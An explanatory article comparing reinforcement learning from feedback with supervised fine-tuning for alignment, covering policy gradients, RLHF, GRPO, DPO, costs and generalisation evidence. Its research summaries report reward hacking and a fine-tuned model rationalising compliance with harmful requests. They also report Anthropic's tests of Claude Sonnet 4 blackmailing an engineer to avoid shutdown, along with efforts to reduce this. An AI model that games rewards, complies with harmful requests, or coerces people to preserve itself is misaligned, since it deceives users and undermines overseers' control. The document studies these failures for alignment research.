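# Reinforcement Learning from Feedback for AI Alignment, and What It Costs Compared with Supervised Learning

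## Background: two ways to train a model, and the units of cost

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains an AI system on judgements of its behaviour. Developers of language models use it for much of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. The usual alternative is supervised learning, in which the model imitates answers that somebody has already written. Imitation is simpler and cheaper, but it requires somebody who can write the answer. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written.

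Both methods start from a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make a large body of existing text as probable as possible.

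Suppose a patient types, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my headache?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so a good answer warns against the combination and sends the patient to a pharmacist or doctor. A model fresh from pretraining may not give that answer. It continues text, and on the web a question like this may be followed by more questions, or by a forum reply from someone who was guessing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem as a mismatch of objectives: predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

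### Imitating a given answer

Call the patient's question $x$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$. Now a pharmacist writes a good answer, $y^*$. Such an example is a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}).$$

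The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. The sum has one term for each token of the pharmacist's answer, so a 100-token answer gives 100 separate corrections, each specifying the token that should have come next.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this calculation is the same as in pretraining. The data differ, and developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer patients' questions rather than write them.

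The formula's weakness is that its gradient pushes the model towards one pharmacist's wording of one answer to the warfarin question, when many answers are acceptable. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and that questions of safety, politeness or tone seldom have a single correct response. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

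### Scoring the model's own answer

In reinforcement learning the policy writes the answer itself. One complete attempt, ending in a score, is an episode (also called a rollout), and the score is the reward, $R$. The aim is a high average reward over the answers that the policy would actually give:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

Nobody can add up every possible answer to a question. But the gradient of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the gradient of $\log \pi$, and substituting this turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over the policy's own answers, which a few samples can estimate. The recipe is to draw an answer, score it, and take a step along $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In practice developers first subtract a baseline, $b$, which gives the policy gradient:

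$$(R - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ sampled from } \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

This expression is nearly the same as the supervised gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes both as one formula with a coefficient in front. The coefficient is always 1 when the answer is a demonstration and depends on the reward when the model generated the answer.

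That small change makes a large difference to what the model can learn from one example. Say the policy replies "Yes, ibuprofen is fine if you take it with food", and earns 0. The zero carries no information about bleeding. The update makes this reply less likely and every other reply a little more likely, including other bad ones. The update also doesn't locate the mistake, because in the simplest version one number multiplies the gradient of every token, harmless or dangerous. The policy learns to warn the patient only once one of its own attempts happens to contain a warning, whereas a demonstration would have supplied the warning word by word. But reinforcement learning can directly make an answer less likely, which imitation of good answers never does.

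The baseline $b$ estimates the expected reward, so $R - b$ measures how much better or worse an answer was than usual. If the policy tries the warfarin question four times and one attempt earns 1 while three earn 0, the average reward is 0.25, which is also the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed). With 0.25 as the baseline, the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25.

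Baselines matter even more when scores are not zeros and ones. Two answers with scores of 7.1 and 6.9 would both get a strong push upwards, and the step would depend mostly on which answers chance had drawn. Subtracting 7 leaves +0.1 and −0.1, which is the part that tells them apart. The subtraction does not bias the result. Probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of $\log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, and any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer drops out of the average step. (An average that includes the answer's own reward, as in the example of the four attempts, only shrinks the expected step by a constant factor.)

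The formula also holds only if $y$ came from the current policy. Training on such answers is called on-policy, and it accounts for much of the extra computation, because after an update the old answers are out of date and the model has to generate new ones. Demonstrations can be reused, and Ouyang and colleagues trained on theirs sixteen times.

### The standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two methods. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and others copied their version.

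A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these taught GPT-3 to answer prompts instead of continuing them. The order matters because a policy that never produces a decent answer gives the later stages nothing to reinforce.

Labellers then made comparisons, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so each ranking produces many comparisons, though they are closely related. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any method that learns from such data has to treat preferences as probabilistic.

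The Bradley-Terry formula does this. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 means that about 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To find the scores, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons. The resulting reward model can score any answer, including one no person has seen. Adding 100 to every score would leave the differences unchanged, so a score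 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. When they trained reward models on some labellers' comparisons and tested them on others', the models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves.

Last comes the reinforcement learning. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training maximises

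$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, frozen after supervised fine-tuning. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers an answer's reward by 0.3 if the answer has become twenty times more likely than it was at the start.

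The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labellers' preferences. If the labellers liked long, confident replies, a policy optimised hard enough would drift towards giving patients such replies, whether or not they were correct. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the people who set it did not want. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as restraining this drift when the reward model is noisy or wrong. It limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the reward model's scores.

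The 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT was trained on in this last stage had no human labels, because the reward model, trained on the earlier comparisons, could score as many answers as the developers wanted. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, at the same size, 85% of the time, and the supervised version ranked between the two. This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the final model also benefited from the comparisons, which the supervised version did not use.

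*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes a shift from the three stages of 2022 to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in 2025, and then to families of specialist models in 2026. Developers train each specialist with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merge the specialists by distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs or token probabilities of others. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

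### PPO and GRPO

Most of the optimisation in the literature uses one of two algorithms. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which InstructGPT used, takes a few steps on each batch of answers and stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction. Its baseline comes from a value model, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward the answer will earn. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and computation.

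*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which keeps the limit on step size but drops the value model. The policy answers the same question many times (64 in that paper's runs). Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that weight. For the four warfarin attempts, the weights are +1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

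### Where the reward comes from

Neither algorithm depends on who or what produced $R$. In RLHF it traces back to people, usually by way of a reward model.

An AI judge is a language model that does the labeller's job. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and developers then train the reward model on its choices. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. For the warfarin question, the criteria might be that the answer mentions bleeding and doesn't tell the patient to stop taking warfarin. Lambert reports that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on such judges wherever no automatic check exists. The textbook offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. If that is right, collecting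 more labels helps more with human labels than with AI labels, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

A program can compute a checkable reward without a judge, by running tests or matching a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward in its simplest form, as 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and uses it directly in GRPO. Checkable rewards are more commonly called "verifiable rewards", the "VR" in the paper's title. They work for a multiple-choice exam question about warfarin but not for the patient's question, because no program can check whether a reply was clear and suitably cautious.

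Much of the research on how reinforcement learning scales uses checkable rewards, in mathematics and code, and its results may not carry over to human feedback. The training objective also differs. Lambert notes that many developers working with checkable rewards switch off the KL penalty, presumably because an exact check is harder for the policy to exploit than a learned score.

### Human judgements, computation and elapsed time

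Training from feedback uses up human judgements, computation and time, and a method that saves one can easily spend more of another.

Human feedback is measured in judgements, each of which is one decision by one person, typically a comparison. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgement costs about one dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Label efficiency is how much a model improves per human judgement.

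Computation is commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic, or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so the amount of computation it represents depends on the type of chip. Compute efficiency is the improvement gained per FLOP or per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, trained mainly on checkable rewards, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, on top of 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. The split between pretraining and later training has shifted a great deal since then. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining will take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation at the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

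Elapsed time is calendar time. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human comparisons delivers its data in weekly batches over six weeks. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open reasoning model, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. Ten times as many GPUs might not have cut this to three days, because each round of on-policy training has to wait for answers from the latest policy, which generates each answer one token at a time. Lambert reports figures from a million episodes in one day of a Microsoft training run, where the median episode took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering. Extra GPUs let more episodes run at the same time but don't make each one faster.

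## Deciding whether a behaviour needs reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually costs more than imitation, so a developer should first ask whether demonstrations would teach the same behaviour. They often would. For example, if every reply should end with a list of sources, the model will copy written examples that do so. The harder cases are behaviours that nobody can demonstrate, and behaviours where a demonstration teaches something its writer did not intend.

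### The early case for feedback, and its price

Paul Christiano, who later worked on InstructGPT, set out much of the argument in *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the website Arbital. It begins with image classification, where people label a set of pictures once and many models can train on the same labels. Christiano's example of a task that doesn't fit this pattern is answering questions, where the usual approach is to collect human answers and train the system to reproduce them.

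One objection to imitation is that it gives zero reward to every answer that differs from the human one. Developers can reward similar answers, or collect several per question, but Christiano considers these fixes very incomplete. Imitation also trains the system to answer as a person would, even when another way would suit its abilities better. The system might be clearest in formulaic, mechanical language. It might outdo the human reviewers on subjects that are easy for it, or do best to admit that it lacks some piece of common sense that every human writer has. In a long conversation, the system's own errors also lead to exchanges that are rare in human dialogue, such as a user explaining at length what the last reply got wrong.

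With feedback, a person scores answers that the system itself gives, and developers can take the questions from its real conversations. But another system will give different answers, and so will the same system after more training. People therefore have to keep scoring answers for as long as training continues, and developers can't build one dataset and reuse it for every new model. Christiano thought this need for human work was an especially hard constraint on AI control, the problem of keeping AI systems doing what people want, because many promising approaches to it need a lot of human interaction.

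The essay also proposes ways to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. Developers can train an evaluator to predict human ratings while using it to train the answering system. They can also ask people about only the most informative cases and make better use of existing data. Christiano saw an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores, because rankings can become stricter as the system improves, while scores would need constant adjustment.

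Developers now call the evaluator a reward model. It scores most answers so that people don't have to, but it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those it was trained on. For InstructGPT, those came mostly from supervised models. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the best current policy, then using them to train a new reward model and a new policy. People therefore have to keep comparing answers as the policy changes, as they did in Christiano's work, but in separate rounds.

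### What a demonstration leaves out

Christiano's point about the zero payoff has an exact form. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write imitation as reinforcement learning with a peculiar reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

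The term $\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}$ is 1 if the policy's answer matches the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise. A reply that gives the warfarin patient the same warning in other words earns nothing. Dividing by $\pi_\theta$ cancels out the demonstration's rarity, so the policy gets a full-strength push even towards wording it would almost never have produced. (The formula describes the training signal. What the model learns is somewhat broader, because raising the probability of one warning also tends to raise that of similar ones.)

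John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of PPO, gave a different argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. He said that training a model to imitate facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. Suppose the pharmacist's demonstration quotes a precise figure for how much a rare drug strengthens warfarin. A model that picked up the figure in pretraining learns to say what it knows, but one that never saw it learns to produce precise-looking numbers whether or not it has any basis for them. If the pharmacist writes "I'm not sure" about something the model does know, the model learns to withhold what it knows. The pharmacist can't see what the model knows, so the demonstrations will contain errors of both kinds.

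A reward can depend on what this particular model gets right. For example, it could be 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward for answering is $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 0.75. This works only if something inside the model tracks its chance of being right, and if the scorer knows the correct answer. Labellers who cannot spot a false figure may well prefer the confident reply, and then reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A supervised alternative is to quiz the model first and write "I don't know" demonstrations for the questions it fails. Those demonstrations fit only that model, so, like feedback, they have to be collected again for each new one. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks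 such as summarisation (21% against 41%), but GPT-3 had neither the demonstrations nor the reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test Schulman's claim.

The argument about situations that the model's own outputs create is strongest for long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of leading somewhere the demonstrations never covered, only 13% of 200-step attempts avoid such situations, and after the first slip the model has no example to follow. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this explains much about language models, because learning to recover from a mistake helps only if the model can backtrack, and a model cannot delete a token it has written. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length and can reject their first attempt, or for agents that can edit a file again. Even in those cases, a person could demonstrate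 the right next step from the place where the model went wrong. The argument therefore supports using on-policy data, but it doesn't settle whether people should demonstrate the right behaviour or judge the model's outputs.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model what not to do. Jiang and colleagues report research in which penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones often matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with checkable rewards. Other methods can also learn from bad answers, because every preference comparison includes a rejected one. On-policy sampling adds examples of the mistakes the current policy makes.

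Finally, reinforcement learning can take a model past the level of the people who wrote its demonstrations, while imitation aims only to match them. In a street-navigation task with a checkable reward, reinforcement learning brought an 11-billion-parameter open model to a 77.8% success rate. The previous best was 44.0%, from a system built on a proprietary model. If people supply the reward, the model is still limited by what they can recognise as good, though that limit may be much higher than what they can write themselves.

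### What InstructGPT established

In InstructGPT's best-known result, from 2022, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This suggested that training on human data could be very effective, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which had learned from demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts.

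Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether more imitation would have been enough. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons against the same supervised baseline, and the T0 model won 26.8%. The baseline was trained on far fewer demonstrations, but they better matched what customers wanted, which was mostly open-ended writing. The public collections leaned towards tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification.

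But InstructGPT also learned from the labellers' comparisons, which the supervised model did not have. A fair test of reinforcement learning has to give both methods the same judgements.

### The same comparisons, with and without on-policy training

Swamy and colleagues ran such a test with human feedback, but first gave a reason to expect no difference. A reward model learns about preferences only from the comparisons, and the policy then learns from the reward model. This extra step can lose information but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences, and optimisation is perfect, training the policy through a reward model gives the same result as fitting it directly to the comparisons.

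Their experiment used human comparisons of summaries and the Pythia series of open models. The offline and online arms both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of better and worse answers. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. The online arm trained a reward model on those same comparisons, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and trained on the pair that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies' win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers cut the number of human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a finished offline policy without new human judgement.

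The explanation for the gain that held up in testing is that a reward model that judges summaries well is simpler than a policy that writes them well. The comparisons are enough to learn the simpler reward model, and on-policy training then searches only among policies that this model would rate highly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. The gain could not have come from new information about preferences, because none was added. More data alone did not explain it either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage made almost no difference.

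If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers built two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online training gained about one point at most. In the other, the score was the overlap with a particular human summary, and online training gained nothing. To judge by that score, a model would need to have learned that summary, and it could then write it out.

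This is the best available test of the claim that feedback helps where people can recognise what they can't produce. It covers only one kind of task, and GPT-4o rather than people did the final judging and supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries. But it turns a general argument into something a developer can check, namely how much easier the behaviour is to judge than to perform.

### Generalising to new situations

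Other controlled comparisons mostly use checkable rewards. The best known, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks whose rules change between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In street navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the navigation from New York to cities around the world. The SFT and RL arms both started from the same briefly fine-tuned model.

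| Change at test time | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the supervised model kept answering in compass directions, whatever the prompt asked for. This failure is real but narrow, and demonstrations that mixed the two vocabularies might have prevented it. The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model revise its answer after a message from the checker. Performance on the new card rule rose by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

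When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, every reinforcement learning run failed, because the base model's output was rambling and the checker could not find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a model with too much fine-tuning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning mainly helps weak base models and can harm strong ones.

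Two studies from 2026 show that the title "SFT Memorizes" is too strong. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons often give supervised fine-tuning too little data. In its experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did about as well at mathematics but worse on the other tests. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had found, closed most of the gap, and adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest. The researchers suggest that incorrect attempts still contain useful intermediate steps.

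The best supervised mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so that training still had to be done first. Part of the original gap may also have been due to answer format. Guessing should score about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. A supervised model in the one-answer experiment scored 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer.

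Too little training can produce the same false impression. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the improvement barely carried over to other subjects. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Scores on graduate-level science questions went from 44.1% to 63.3%, and coding scores from 37.5% to 55.1%. The supervised model also beat one trained with GRPO on all five reasoning tests, with the same problems and number of updates, although the two runs did not use equal computation. These gains depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality cut the coding score to 20.4%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model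 gained little or nothing.

The same training on long reasoning about mathematics made the models comply with harmful requests much more often. In 67.3% of responses, the model justified compliance using phrases such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. The experiment shows that imitation can generalise in unwanted ways, but it compares only two kinds of demonstration, so it leaves open whether reinforcement learning would have been safer.

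For reasoning, supervised training on many verified answers from a strong model can replace much of what reinforcement learning provides. This is mostly untested for honesty or tact.

### Keeping old abilities

The evidence for reinforcement learning is firmer on forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a checkable reward and no KL penalty. They compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

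Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, it explained 71%.

A small calculation shows why on-policy training moves the policy less. Suppose a policy already answers correctly 40% of the time, in many different wordings. Keeping only its correct answers makes each of them 2.5 times as likely, and the divergence from the old policy is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.9$. Now suppose that it learns to give a single demonstrated answer, one it would previously have written once in a thousand attempts. The divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Both policies are now always correct, but the second has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient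 training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one. (The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction from the measure that best predicted forgetting, but in the image experiment the two predicted it almost equally well.)

They then separated two features of reinforcement learning that usually come together, on-policy data and penalties for wrong answers. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that penalised them behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. So the protection came from the policy's own samples, and the penalties contributed little. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and suggests that refreshing the samples at the start of each pass through the data may be enough.

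This matters for cost, because sampling from the model and fine-tuning it on its correct answers is close to supervised learning. A developer can sometimes also fine-tune on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this preserved old abilities as well as reinforcement learning itself did. But copying another model's outputs doesn't always work this well. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned a coding task from a copy of itself that was given extra feedback. Fine-tuning on the copy's successful answers taught the model less than on-policy training did, and made it lose more of its old abilities.

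Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting, and it can learn a new task more slowly than supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which follows a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions, finds that supervised fine-tuning learns the new task faster, and that KL divergence alone doesn't fully predict what the model forgets. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also cause forgetting. InstructGPT's training lowered scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation despite the KL penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in updates on pretraining text to reverse most of the decline.

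### Questions for sorting behaviours

1. Can a person or another model already demonstrate the behaviour well? If so, start with supervised fine-tuning. House style, output formats and standard drug warnings belong here, and so does any skill for which a capable model can supply plenty of checked answers.
2. Is a good answer much easier to recognise than to write? Long, open-ended answers usually are, and they are good candidates for reinforcement learning. For very short or fixed answers, it will probably add little to fitting the judgements directly.
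3. Does the right answer depend on this model's own knowledge or mistakes? Admitting ignorance and recovering from an error halfway through a task both do. Such behaviours need on-policy data, and judging the model's attempts is usually cheaper than writing new demonstrations for each model.
4. Would losing old abilities be costly? That also favours on-policy data, but fine-tuning the model on its own best answers may be enough.
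5. Does the model ever succeed now? If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce, and demonstrations have to come first.
6. Can the judge tell a good answer from a convincing bad one? If not, reinforcement learning will train the model to be convincing, and the money is better spent on improving the judge.

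## Supervised methods that can replace reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle in which the policy answers, a judge scores the answers, and the developer updates the policy. Supervised methods save money by leaving out part of this cycle. A developer can sample and score once and then train the model to imitate the best answers, or skip the sampling and train it on comparisons people have already made. A developer can even train the model without judgements, using documents about how it should behave.

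### Imitating the best answers

Suppose the policy answers the warfarin question four times and a judge picks the one reply that warns about bleeding. The developer fine-tunes on that reply and discards the other three. If the reward is checkable, the developer keeps every answer that passes. For human feedback, developers commonly use best-of-$n$, keeping whichever of $n$ answers a reward model scores highest.

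Filtering is a simple policy gradient. Set the reward to 1 for kept answers and 0 for the rest, with no baseline:

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \begin{cases}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if the developer keeps } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the supervised gradient, so the first update on freshly filtered answers is a genuine reinforcement learning step. Later updates reuse the same answers even though the policy has changed. Jiang and colleagues cite a result for this case, which is that fine-tuning on filtered answers raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. If $q$ is the older policy that wrote the answers,

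$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[R \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant},$$

because any positive number $z$ is at least $1 + \ln z$. The two sides are equal while the policy is still $q$. Once a kept answer has become ten times as likely, it counts for 10 in the true objective but only 3.3 in the bound. After long training the bound is therefore loose, and the simplest remedy is to sample and filter again with the new policy.

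Filtering loses information by discarding the bad answers. A policy gradient with a baseline lowers the probability of bad replies such as "Yes, ibuprofen is fine", but filtering never does so directly. On fresh samples the two updates agree on average, though the filtered one depends more on which answers happen to be drawn. Best-of-$n$ also ignores how good the winner was, so the best of four poor replies is reinforced as strongly as the best of four good ones. Extra sampling also helps less and less. Even with a perfect judge, the best of 4 answers beats 80% of the policy's answers on average, the best of 16 beats 94%, and the best of 64 beats 98%.

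A more serious limit is that filtering can keep a good answer only if the policy writes one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran into this in *Teaching Claude Why* when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. They sampled Claude's responses to similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 in which an AI judge saw no misconduct, and fine-tuned on those. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

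The researchers then generated samples with an extra instruction that prompted Claude to reason about its ethical obligations as it answered, and they removed the instruction before training. Fine-tuning on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. Claude behaved well in both datasets, so the first filter had selected the right actions, but it couldn't select for good reasons because the original samples seldom contained them.

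The most efficient dataset was less similar to the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, then rewrites the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, with a misalignment rate of about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, and that they used supervised fine-tuning for most experiments because it let them iterate faster. AI models, rather than people, made all the judgements.

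Checking answers one at a time also misses faults that only appear across a whole dataset. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, describes training Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but so many contained a clarifying question that the model asked for clarification even when the user wrote "What is 1+1?". Reinforcement learning could have corrected this by scoring the model's replies to simple questions. The team instead had another model search the data for recurring patterns before training, and mixed in ordinary chat data.

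### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from rejected answers as well as chosen ones, and does so without a reward model. Its derivation starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. For one question, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Define a new policy by multiplying each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

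$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

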